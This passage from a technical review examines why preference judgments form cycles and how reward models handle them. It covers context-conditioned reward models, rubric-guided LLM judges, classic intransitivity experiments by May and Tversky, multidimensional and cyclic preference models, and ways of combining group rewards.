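None of this helps if the judges have no preference to report. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether judges disagree because of lasting differences between them, because they are indifferent but forced to choose, or both. MultiPref let its judges declare a tie, but Halpern and colleagues removed those answers before training.

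## Does stating the context of a comparison remove the ambiguity?

Hidden groups are hard to recover because nobody recorded what the judges had in mind. Developers can avoid this problem by stating the context before judges choose. If a cycle appears only because judges imagine different situations, stating one situation should remove it. This works only if judges and reward models follow the stated context and someone supplies the right one.

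*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) splits reward modelling into two steps. The first chooses a context for the prompt, which may be a criterion, a scenario or a user profile, and the second scores each response given that context. Pitis and colleagues start by observing that annotators sometimes agree on the better of two responses only about 65% of the time. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues argue that many choices between responses, perhaps most, are not basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

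### Three contexts that produce a cycle

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A is fast but hard on the wool, and explains a little of the chemistry. Answer B takes longer, is the gentlest on the wool, and explains nothing. Answer C is slow and fairly gentle, and explains the chemistry fully. The table gives each answer's score in three contexts.

| Context | A | B | C | Ranking |
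|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guests arrive in ten minutes | 3 | 2 | 1 | A > B > C |
| The jumper is an heirloom | 1 | 3 | 2 | B > C > A |
| The user is studying chemistry | 2 | 1 | 3 | C > A > B |

Judges who see only the question must guess the context. If a third of them assume each context, and all then choose without error, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Stating any one of the contexts makes their ranking consistent. *ELSPR* gives a similar explanation for some cycles in AI judges' choices, where each response is best on a different quality, such as rigour or vividness.

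*Beyond Arrow* (2026) finds cycles of this kind in real measurements. The researchers treated six measures of a language model's performance, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters. They searched for combinations of three models and three measures that produce a majority cycle, and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Each subject offers many such combinations to search, so the result shows that these cycles exist but not how common they are.

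If the context stays unknown, there are two ways to combine the rows of the table. Averaging the Bradley-Terry probabilities preserves the cycle, with a 53% majority for each pair. Pitis and colleagues instead average the scores, weighting each context by its probability given the prompt. All three answers then tie at 2, so the cycle disappears. This method is meant to determine what a model should prefer when the context is unknown, not to reproduce the judges' pooled choices.

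### Two sources of error

Pitis and colleagues derive a limit on how far a reward model's estimate can be from this average. For a given pair of responses, let D(z) be the true gap between their scores in context z and d(z) the model's estimate of that gap. Let p(z) be the true probability of the context and q(z) the model's estimate of it. The error in the average gap is

Σ p(z)D(z) − Σ q(z)d(z),

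where the sums run over all contexts. Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)d(z) gives

Σ p(z)[D(z) − d(z)] + Σ d(z)[p(z) − q(z)].

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes of its parts, and therefore

|error| ≤ Σ p(z)|D(z) − d(z)| + Σ |d(z)| × |p(z) − q(z)|.

The first term measures how badly the model misjudges the two responses within each context. The second measures how badly it guesses the context, and gives more weight to contexts in which the model sees a large gap between the responses. When a single context c is correct and the model guesses g, the bound becomes

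|D(c) − d(g)| ≤ |D(c) − d(c)| + |d(c) − d(g)|.

Suppose the jumper is an heirloom, but a model whose scores are correct in every context infers that guests are arriving. The true gap between A and B is −2, but the model's answer is +1. The first term is 0, so the wrong inference accounts for the whole error of 3. The same inference causes no error when the model compares B with C, because B leads by one point in both contexts.

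The bound holds for any set of contexts, so it does not prove that adding contexts reduces the total error. With no contexts, only the first term remains. A context such as "the preferred response is B" eliminates the first term, but guessing that context is as hard as predicting which response is preferred. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts lie between these extremes. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than possible responses, which would make contexts easier to collect.

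### Preferences that reverse with the context

To test the second step, Pitis and colleagues took more than 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, and had GPT-4 Turbo write two responses and two opposing criteria for each prompt. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response covers nutrition and history, the second covers economics, and each criterion favours a different response. Every criterion has a matching scenario, such as a school project for a nutrition class, which implies the criterion without stating it.

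Every preference flips under the alternative context, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance. The researchers fine-tuned a Mistral 7B reward model on about 34,000 comparisons, most of them from the new data. The table shows accuracy on new prompts.

| Model | No context | Criterion stated | Scenario stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, before fine-tuning | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
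| Mistral reward model, after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The fine-tuned model had the advantage of training on examples from the same source. The task is also easy by design, since Pitis and colleagues discarded examples in which the context did not clearly favour one response. They checked 100 examples of each kind themselves and agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels. On other researchers' dataset, which uses system prompts as contexts, the fine-tuned model improved from 51.7% to 78.7%.

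These results show that context can reverse a preference, as the jumper example requires. They provide no evidence about cycles, because each prompt has only two responses. The data are also synthetic, and GPT-4 Turbo generated the contexts specifically to reverse the preference.

### When someone has to guess the context

Real comparisons rarely come with a stated context. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models, and had GPT-4 supply the missing criteria. In one version, they gave GPT-4 the prompt and both responses and had it choose the better response, then write a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. With these criteria, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

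In the other version, GPT-4 also saw which response the user had chosen, and accuracy reached 90.9%. The criterion may have revealed that choice, so no developer could achieve this accuracy on new comparisons. The difference between 78.1% and 90.9% therefore overstates how much a better guess at the context could improve accuracy. In both versions, GPT-4 wrote a new criterion for each pair after reading both responses, so the contexts were flexible enough that they could explain any cycle.

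Stated contexts helped more when the researchers knew the purpose of the comparison. RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, consists of subsets with different aims, and Pitis and colleagues wrote a context for most of them by hand. One context, for example, was that the response should refuse to give a dangerous answer. With these contexts, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1%.

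A user profile is harder to tailor to one comparison, because the same description applies to every prompt. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to invent five users and choose between responses as each would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of each user's choices and asked it to infer that user's profile. The table shows how well the fine-tuned reward model predicted each user's other choices.

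| Profile given to the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Inferred from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
| Inferred from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Inferred from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
| The true profile | 80.3% |

Thirty-two comparisons thus recover about 85% of the benefit of the true profile. Results vary a lot between users. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4% for one user but only from 53.0% to 60.5% for another. Real people may be harder to describe, since here the same language model wrote the profiles, made the choices and inferred the profiles from those choices. The PRISM experiments also had far fewer comparisons available, about four per person.

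Even the true profile does not settle every comparison. When GPT-4 Turbo scored each response separately using the true profiles, its scores agreed with only 73.8% of the choices it had made by comparing the responses side by side. Random tie-breaking explains part of the discrepancy.

### Models that ignore the stated context

Pitis and colleagues also gave the models two perverse criteria. In one, they asked for nonsensical responses and random ratings, which should reduce accuracy to 50%. In the other, they asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher, which should push accuracy well below 50%. The table shows how often each model still agreed with the users' original choices on Chatbot Arena.

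| Model | No criterion | "Nonsense" | "Bad examples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM 13B | 77.1% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral reward model, before fine-tuning | 77.6% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Mistral reward model, after fine-tuning | 77.2% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

A model that reversed all its choices under the second criterion would see its score fall from 77% to 23%, and no model came close to that drop. UltraRM largely ignored both criteria. Fine-tuning helped, but the model that reached 98.5% on the researchers' own data still chose the better response about half the time when the criterion asked for the worse one. A model can therefore be accurate on ordinary criteria and still fail to follow an unusual one.

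*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram et al., 2026) ran a similar test with rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. For 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, the study kept the responses fixed and reversed the meaning of one criterion. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have changed its pass-or-fail verdict every time, but it did so in 16.8% of cases for one language model's responses and 32.2% for another's. Some of the failures may be due to flaws in the reversed criteria, which another small language model wrote, though the researchers checked them. The judge is also a small model from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

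Wang and colleagues avoided badly reversed contexts in their label-reversal test by using only cases where the dataset's own rules imply that the preferred response changes. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a finer test for a model that takes example comparisons as its context. The researchers reverse the labels on 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and check whether the model's predictions shift by the same proportion.

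### Reward models that read principles and rubrics

RewardAnything (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is probably the strongest dedicated model among recent work of this kind. The eight-billion-parameter model takes a written principle, a prompt and a list of responses, reasons about them, and then scores and ranks every response. Yu, Zeng and colleagues wrote 200 principles, trained the model on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50.

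| Model | Accuracy on new principles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, from which RewardAnything was built | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything without principles | 67.4% |

RewardAnything nearly matches GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 were two of the four language models whose judgments produced the benchmark's correct answers. A version that was never given a principle was right on two thirds of the pairs. Much of the benchmark therefore tests general quality, and the principle accounts for at most 14.5 points of RewardAnything's accuracy. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the model reverses a preference when the principle changes.

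Most tests of this kind use labels from language models, but *RLBFF* (2025), which trains reward models on short yes-or-no principles, includes a benchmark with human labels. It has 487 samples for which three annotators agreed on the answer to a question such as whether the response contains repetitions.

A longer context can make it harder for a model to choose the right response. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, described each of 288 synthetic users with about 200 statements of values and four of style. The best models chose the right response less than 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with more than 99% with only the relevant statements. The higher figure is partly a result of selection, because the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was always right when given the relevant statements. Even so, the best models had trouble picking the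 relevant statements out of a full profile. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different responses, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the two steps more directly. Language-model judges evaluated 1,147 pairs of responses under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with a rubric written by human experts who had not seen the responses.

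| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

In terms of the error bound, choosing the wrong criteria accounts for 22 to 28 points of these judges' errors, and mistakes in applying the right criteria account for most of the remaining 15 to 18. Generating more rubrics per prompt did not help. The best of five generation methods recovered only 54% of the criteria in the human rubrics. These gaps are probably larger than usual because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many where the worse response was longer or better formatted.

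### Criteria that do not settle the choice

Even a correct rubric can fail to determine a winner. Suppose the criteria for cleaning the jumper are that the method is fast, gentle and well explained, but the rubric doesn't specify which quality matters most. No answer is best on all three, so the rubric doesn't support any of the three possible preferences. To name a winner, a judge has to add a priority that nobody stated.

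In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told six open-weight models, acting as judges without step-by-step reasoning, which of two responses had won each of five pass-or-fail criteria. The instructions allowed the judges to name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly prohibited majority voting. The criteria conflicted in 1,345 cases, and the judges still named a winner in 9% to 81% of them, depending on the model. Across the six models, 577 of these choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the responses, and all 577 favoured the response that had won more criteria.

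With pass-or-fail criteria, this majority rule amounts to counting how many criteria each response passes, so it cannot cause cycles. Finer grades make cycles possible, as in the jumper example, where A beats B on speed and explanation, B beats C on speed and gentleness, and C beats A on gentleness and explanation. A judge who applied the rule to these grades would have cyclic preferences, even when given the full rubric.

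Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit and the judges received the results for each criterion. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. Problems remained when judges had to read the responses. When the rubric did not say how to resolve conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, failed to state the priority behind its decision in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. On real responses from the MultiPref dataset, it named a winner in 16 of 45 conflicts despite an explicit rule against doing so, perhaps because it scored the criteria differently from the human raters.

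### Has anyone counted cycles within a stated context?

A reward model that scores each response separately cannot produce a cycle within a fixed context, whatever the judges prefer. The fine-tuned model of Pitis and colleagues works this way, and so does the usual rubric reward, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as a weighted sum of criterion scores. Developers who train language models on checklist scores, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), therefore give each response a single number if the rubric and its weights are the same for every response to a prompt.

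RewardAnything offers no such guarantee. It always ranks the responses within a single list, but it reads the whole list before scoring any of them. A response's score could therefore change when it is listed with different responses, and ranking three responses two at a time could produce a cycle. Yu and colleagues do not test for this in their main experiments.

The more important question is whether the judges who supply the labels have cyclic preferences within a stated context, and the benchmarks were not built to show this. RubricBench and the data of Pitis and colleagues compare only two responses at a time, and a cycle needs at least three. *RMGAP* (2026) rewrites prompts so that each response becomes the favourite under one of them, which leaves the order of the others open. Yu and colleagues have several responses for each principle, but they kept only rankings on which most of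 their four judges agreed. Each judge had scored every response, so no single judge could have a cycle. The pooled preferences also could not form a cycle of three responses with at least three of the four judges behind each preference. The three shares of judges would add up to at least 2.25, but they cannot exceed 2, because a consistent judge can hold at most two of the three preferences in such a cycle.

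*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tests transitivity but does not vary the criteria. LLM judges that compared responses in pairs were intransitive more often when they reasoned before judging, even though reasoning made them more accurate. Some methods that compare the distributions of separately assigned scores had almost no transitivity violations.

A direct test would state one context and have the same judges compare all three pairs several times, in both orders. Order matters because averaging over both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% for stronger judges in Xu and colleagues' study. The closest existing evidence comes from Chawla, Thompson and Young, who found violations of strong stochastic transitivity in seven language models, even on questions such as which of two cities has more people, where the only criterion is explicit and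 involves no trade-off.

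## Does scoring several qualities separately remove the cycles?

A judge who knows the context may still have to weigh several qualities against one another. A multidimensional reward model scores these qualities separately, but the judge has to choose one response. How the judge combines the qualities determines whether the judge's choices can form a cycle.

### How one person can have cyclic preferences

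In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that people who choose by several criteria will sometimes have circular preferences, which no utility scale can represent. He asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) describe the three candidates in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*

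| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Seventeen students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and none had the opposite cycle. In each of these choices, the preferred candidate was better on two of the three qualities, so May concluded that the 17 students chose whichever candidate was better on most of the qualities. The other 45 students ranked the candidates consistently, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

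The cycles could come from mistakes even though they all run in the same direction. A student who ranks by intelligence and makes one mistake, when comparing A with C, produces exactly this cycle. But if every comparison had the same error rate, students with consistent rankings would produce this cycle at most 15% of the time, and 27% of May's students had it. Mistakes could account for more of the cycles if some comparisons were much harder than others. Bar-Hillel and Margalit also note that May ran the experiment informally and that the choices were hypothetical.

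Two qualities can be enough for a cycle, as Tversky (1969) shows in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Suppose an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but doesn't fully trust the intelligence test. If two applicants' test scores differ by one point or less, the employer chooses the more experienced one.

| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
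| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer prefers X to Y and Y to Z because of their experience, since the intelligence gap within each pair is too small to matter. But the gaps add up to two points between X and Z, so the employer prefers Z, the more intelligent candidate, to X. Tversky suggests that car buyers do something similar. A customer starts with a $2,089 car and adds power steering, a radio and other extras, each of which seems worth its price. The total reaches $2,593, and he then realises he would rather have the basic car and keep the $504.

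Tversky also tested this kind of rule on 36 students, who chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He selected the 15 students who tended to ignore small gaps in ability, then designed new applicants to match each student's threshold. These students' choices formed cycles in 30.7% of triples. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, compared with 19.9% for the best-fitting choice rates that had no majority cycle.

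Tversky was testing whether he could produce cycles reliably, not how common they are, and both the selection and the design made cycles more likely. Rankings that changed between choices could also have raised the figure above 19.9%.

### Three ways to combine the same scores

The following scores for three responses show what each way of combining qualities permits.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
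|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The ranking is A > B > C on accuracy, B > C > A on brevity and C > A > B on tone. A weighted sum with equal weights gives totals of 18 for A, 17 for B and 16 for C, so the model ranks A first and C last. Other fixed weights may change the order but cannot produce a cycle.

The weights can also depend on the prompt, as they do in ArmoRM, a multidimensional reward model from 2024. If the user asks for a single sentence, such a model might give brevity 60% of the weight and the other two qualities 20% each. The totals become 4.8 for A, 6.6 for B and 5.2 for C, which changes the ranking to B > C > A. All three comparisons use the same prompt, and therefore the same weights, so they still can't form a cycle.

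Models like ArmoRM, which combine scores in a weighted sum, cannot represent any preference cycle among responses to the same prompt, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) understate the problem in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* when they write that such models "may still struggle" with intransitive preferences. Prompt-dependent weights are still useful when people value different qualities in different kinds of answer.

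Judges may instead compare two responses quality by quality. In Tversky's additive-difference model, a judge takes the gap on each quality, converts it into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results. The judge prefers A to B if

φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + φ₃(d₃) > 0,

where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are A's leads over B on the three qualities. Each function φ increases with the gap, and φ(−d) = −φ(d), so a lead for one response counts equally as a deficit for the other. A weighted sum corresponds to functions that multiply each gap by a constant. Counting the qualities on which each response is better corresponds to step functions, which give every lead the same value, however small. Squaring the gaps while keeping their signs gives large gaps more influence.

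| Comparison | Accuracy gap | Brevity gap | Tone gap | Sum of gaps | Qualities won | Sum of signed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 2 | −5 | 4 | 1, so A | A, 2 to 1 | −5, so B |
| B minus C | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1, so B | B, 2 to 1 | −7, so C |
| C minus A | −5 | 2 | 1 | −2, so A | C, 2 to 1 | −20, so A |

Adding the gaps gives the same ranking as adding the scores, A > B > C. Counting how many qualities each response wins produces a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and squaring the gaps produces the opposite cycle. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the cycles come entirely from how the judge combines them.

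Tversky proves that with three or more qualities, his model guarantees a ranking for every possible set of options only if all the functions are linear. With two qualities, the functions may be curved but must have the same shape after rescaling. With one quality, cycles never occur. A nonlinear rule can still produce a ranking for a particular set. For example, a judge who ignores gaps smaller than three points and adds up the rest would rank these responses B > A > C.

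The theorem also covers judges who choose at random, with the probability of choosing an option increasing with its total advantage. With three or more qualities, such a judge either satisfies strong stochastic transitivity or has a majority cycle among some possible options. If the language models that Chawla, Thompson and Young tested compare options this way, their violations of strong stochastic transitivity imply that they have such cycles, though not necessarily among the items in the experiment.

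### Weights that change with the pair

Squaring a gap is the same as weighting it by its size. Brevity has a weight of 5 when the judge compares A with B, but 3 when it compares B with C. Weights that change from one comparison to the next can produce cycles.

Missing information can have the same effect. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe an experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy in which people gave more weight to a quality when they knew both options' scores on it. Bar-Hillel and Margalit illustrate the consequence with three students competing for a scholarship.

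| Student | English | Maths | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | B | – |
| Y | B | – | A |
| Z | – | A | B |

Each student has one A and one B, so averaging the grades gives a three-way tie. A judge who compares each pair on the subject they share prefers X to Y on English, Y to Z on history and Z to X on maths, which is a cycle. The same could happen with language models' responses if, for instance, the judge can compare code quality only when both responses contain code.

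Requiring a larger majority of qualities does not prevent cycles either. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that choosing the option that is better on at least eleven of twelve qualities can still produce a cycle among twelve options.

Repeated choices can show whether a judge counts how many qualities favor each option or switches between qualities. Suppose a judge picks one of the three qualities in the example at random for each comparison. A then beats B two thirds of the time, and B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. The three rates add up to 2, the most that any mixture of rankings allows. A judge who counts the qualities makes the same three choices every time, so the rates add up to 3, which is over that limit.

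A multidimensional reward model can represent the counting judge if it keeps the scores separate and combines the differences between two responses' scores with a nonlinear rule. It still needs to read each response only once, because the comparison is simple arithmetic on the scores. But it no longer gives the language model a single reward to maximise.

### Should a reward model copy these cycles?

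When Tversky interviewed his students after the applicant experiment, none had noticed that their preferences were cyclic. One student saw his own results and said he must have made a mistake, but after hearing the threshold rule explained, he called it a reasonable way to choose. Tversky also cites an unpublished study by MacCrimmon with some evidence that people who discover their own cycles tend to revise their choices.

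Tversky regards such rules as shortcuts that usually approximate a person's true preferences with less effort. If he is right, a fixed weighted sum may be closer to what judges would prefer after reflection than a model that reproduces their cycles. But the weights are hard to choose, because the judges' cyclic choices don't determine a single correct set.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit think the demand for a ranking is strong but not always decisive. Suppose someone considers a dozen qualities equally important, knows only which option is better on each, and cannot say how much of one quality is worth giving up for another. That person would be very tempted to choose the option that is better on eleven of the twelve. AI judges that receive only the winner on each rubric criterion are in a similar position.

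Cycles cause practical problems in either case. Suppose a developer uses the counting rule to select one of the three responses in a knockout. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. The response left out of the first round always wins, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons.

How judges see the responses may affect how often cycles occur. Tversky argues that people are more likely to form an overall value for each option when they see the options one at a time, and to compare the gaps between them when they see the options quality by quality. He gives the example of a political campaign, where candidates can either present their whole programmes in turn or answer each question together. By the same reasoning, having judges score each response separately should discourage cycles, while having them compare responses side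 by side on each criterion could encourage them.

### A test built from quality ratings

Zhang and colleagues developed the General Preference Model (GPM), a pairwise preference model that gives each response a list of numbers and can represent cycles. To test it, they built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness.

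The researchers took prompts with at least three rated responses and looked for sets of three in which, for example, A was rated above B for honesty, B above C for truthfulness, and C above A for helpfulness. They recorded these as preferences for A over B, B over C, and C over A. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 instances, each leaving out one of the four qualities. The table compares GPM with a Bradley-Terry reward model, both using Gemma 2B as the base model.

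| Qualities in the cycle | Bradley-Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Any ranking gets at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so a single score cannot exceed 66.7% accuracy if each comparison counts equally. The Bradley-Terry model came within about five points of that limit on three of the four datasets. Zhang and colleagues say that the model performs like random guessing, which describes only its result on the fourth.

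GPM can represent preferences that a single score cannot. But these data do not show that anyone has such preferences, because no judge chose between the responses overall. Zhang and colleagues created the cycles by changing the quality that decided each comparison. The cycle disappears once a reward model receives the name of that quality, because the model can then score A above B on honesty, B above C on truthfulness and C above A on helpfulness without contradiction. The original ratings already provide these scores, so a Bradley-Terry model conditioned on the quality could in principle also reach 100%.

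Zhang and colleagues' worked example uses only two qualities. C beats A and A beats B on honesty, while B beats C on helpfulness. Separate rankings by honesty and helpfulness explain all three preferences. The test therefore supports telling the model which quality decides each comparison as much as it supports using a cyclic model. A conditioned model would fail only if the judge's choices were also cyclic within a single quality or checklist item.

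The direction of a constructed cycle can also be arbitrary. In the example with accuracy, brevity and tone, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A if accuracy decides the first pair, brevity the second and tone the third. Every preference reverses if brevity decides the first pair, tone the second and accuracy the third. A model cannot infer from the responses alone which quality the researchers used for each pair. Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on the dataset it was trained on, though with different comparison pairs, so its perfect scores do not show that it could predict the direction of such cycles for new prompts.

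A fairer comparison would add a Bradley-Terry model that receives the name of the quality being judged. If that model matched GPM, GPM's whole advantage would be due to the original Bradley-Terry model not having the name. GPM would still be useful if the deciding quality varied from pair to pair and nobody had recorded it.

### Adding a response that beats the cycle

Huang and colleagues made the test harder by adding a fourth response that outperforms the other three on every selected quality. Each set has six comparisons, three involving the best response and three forming the cycle. They compared GPM with their own Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), which adds an ordinary reward score to a cyclic part like GPM's. The two parts resemble those in the HodgeRank split, except that HRC learns them together.

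Both models first learned to recognise the best response, and accuracy rose from about 50% to about 75%, the expected accuracy for a model that gets the three easy comparisons right and guesses on the other three. Accuracy then rose towards 100% as the models learned the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster than a version of GPM with four numbers per response, and finished with higher accuracy. A version of GPM with two numbers per response failed to learn the cycle.

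The reward score makes it easier to represent a response that beats all the others, even when those others form a cycle. A single score without the cyclic part could get at most five of the six comparisons right, or 83%. But separate quality scores also solve this version of the problem, because the fourth response ranks first on every quality. HRC's advantage over GPM is therefore not evidence that it would outperform a model conditioned on the quality that decides each comparison.

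HRC's lead is small on RewardBench 2, which tests whether models can identify correct responses among several candidates. The table shows average accuracy, with GPM and HRC each represented by the better of the two tested sizes.

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

The benchmark separates correct responses from incorrect ones, so its labels cannot form cycles. HRC's gain of 0.9 to 1.7 points over Bradley-Terry must therefore come from something other than representing cycles in the test data. The additional numbers may help the model learn, or the choice between two sizes may have slightly favoured HRC.

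The size of HRC's cyclic part is also not a valid measure of how cyclic people's preferences are, because that part is purely cyclic only if the lists of numbers it assigns to responses average to zero. In a version trained on ordinary preference data, Huang and colleagues found averages of about 0.13 and −0.51, and they acknowledge that the cyclic part may also have learned some of the ranking.

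### When the scores rise and fall together

Separate scores can explain a cycle only if different qualities favour different responses. Often they favour the same one, because a capable language model may write answers that are more accurate, clearer and more helpful. Judges can also let a good overall impression raise every rating (the halo effect). In UltraFeedback, honesty and truthfulness are so close in meaning that their ratings are probably similar.

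A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose, as in the UltraFeedback test, that one quality decides between A and B, another between B and C, and another between C and A. Let the scores follow bell curves, with correlation ρ between any two qualities of the same response and no correlation between responses. A's lead over B and B's lead over C both involve B, but with opposite signs, so the correlation between these two leads is −ρ/2. The same holds for the other two pairs of leads. A standard formula for three correlated normal variables then gives the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A:

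1/8 − (3/4π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

| Correlation between qualities | Probability of this cycle |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18.5% |
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.5% |
| 0.8 | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0% |

When the quality scores have a correlation of 0.9, the cycle is about nine times rarer than when they are independent. Qualities that conflict, such as brevity and completeness, make it more common. So the number of cycles in a constructed test depends heavily on which qualities the researchers choose.

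High correlations also make the remaining cycles harder to trust. When the scores for two qualities are almost identical, a small rating error can reverse the order of two responses on one of them. Searching thousands of prompts for such reversals will turn up cycles, but many may result from rating errors.

The cause of the correlation matters too. If some responses really are better on every quality, one score captures most of what judges care about, and there are few cycles to explain. If the halo effect is responsible, the judge may have chosen a response for its brevity and then rated it highly on everything. The ratings would not show which quality decided the choice, and no way of combining them could recover it. Having different people rate each quality would keep one person's overall impression from influencing every score.

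## What should one model do when the conditioned rewards conflict?

A conditioned reward model can rank the responses consistently for every group without determining which response the language model should give. If the language model receives the user's group or the context as input, it can follow the matching reward. If one answer has to serve everyone, the developer must combine the rewards, and the cycle may return, depending on how they are combined.

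Suppose the three groups from the original example are equally large and a conditioned model has learned these rewards.

| Group | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | A > B > C |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 3 | B > C > A |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | C > A > B |
| Sum | 12 | 11 | 7 | A > B > C |

### When the model knows whom it is answering

A model that knows the user's group gives A to group 1, B to group 2 and C to group 3. The rewards are 10, 6 and 4, for a total of 20, whereas the best single answer totals only 12. No cycle arises, because each user's answer depends on one ranking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simpler case with two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two responses. Any fixed answer, or any fixed mix of the two, satisfies half the users on average, while a model that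 knows the user's type satisfies everyone.

Halpern and colleagues, in their work on pairwise calibrated rewards, suggest other options for a developer who has trained a separate language model on each reward function. The system can show several models' answers side by side, merge them into one statement, or pick a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. They also warn that extreme personalisation may reinforce biases and create echo chambers, which is one reason they prefer a small set of reward functions to a separate one for every user.

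Sometimes everyone has to be given the same answer, as with the wording of a public notice or a company's rule about which requests its model refuses. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) points out that learning a separate reward for each group does not determine how a single model should behave.

### Averaging the rewards

Adding or averaging the rewards gives each response one number, so the result is always a ranking. Here A wins, although groups 2 and 3 both prefer C to A, because they favor C by only 3 and 2 points, while group 1 favors A over C by 10.

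The case for averaging is that strong preferences should count for more than weak ones, as in the earlier example of the admissions assistant.

The main objection is that we can learn little from comparisons about how strong one group's preferences are relative to another's. If we multiply group 1's rewards by 0.4, the sums become 6, 8 and 7, and B wins. If we multiply them by 0.1, the sums are 3, 6.5 and 7, and C wins. Group 1's ranking is the same in both cases. If we rescale every group's rewards to run from 0 to 1, all three responses tie at 1.5, so A's lead comes entirely from the assumption that group 1 cares more.

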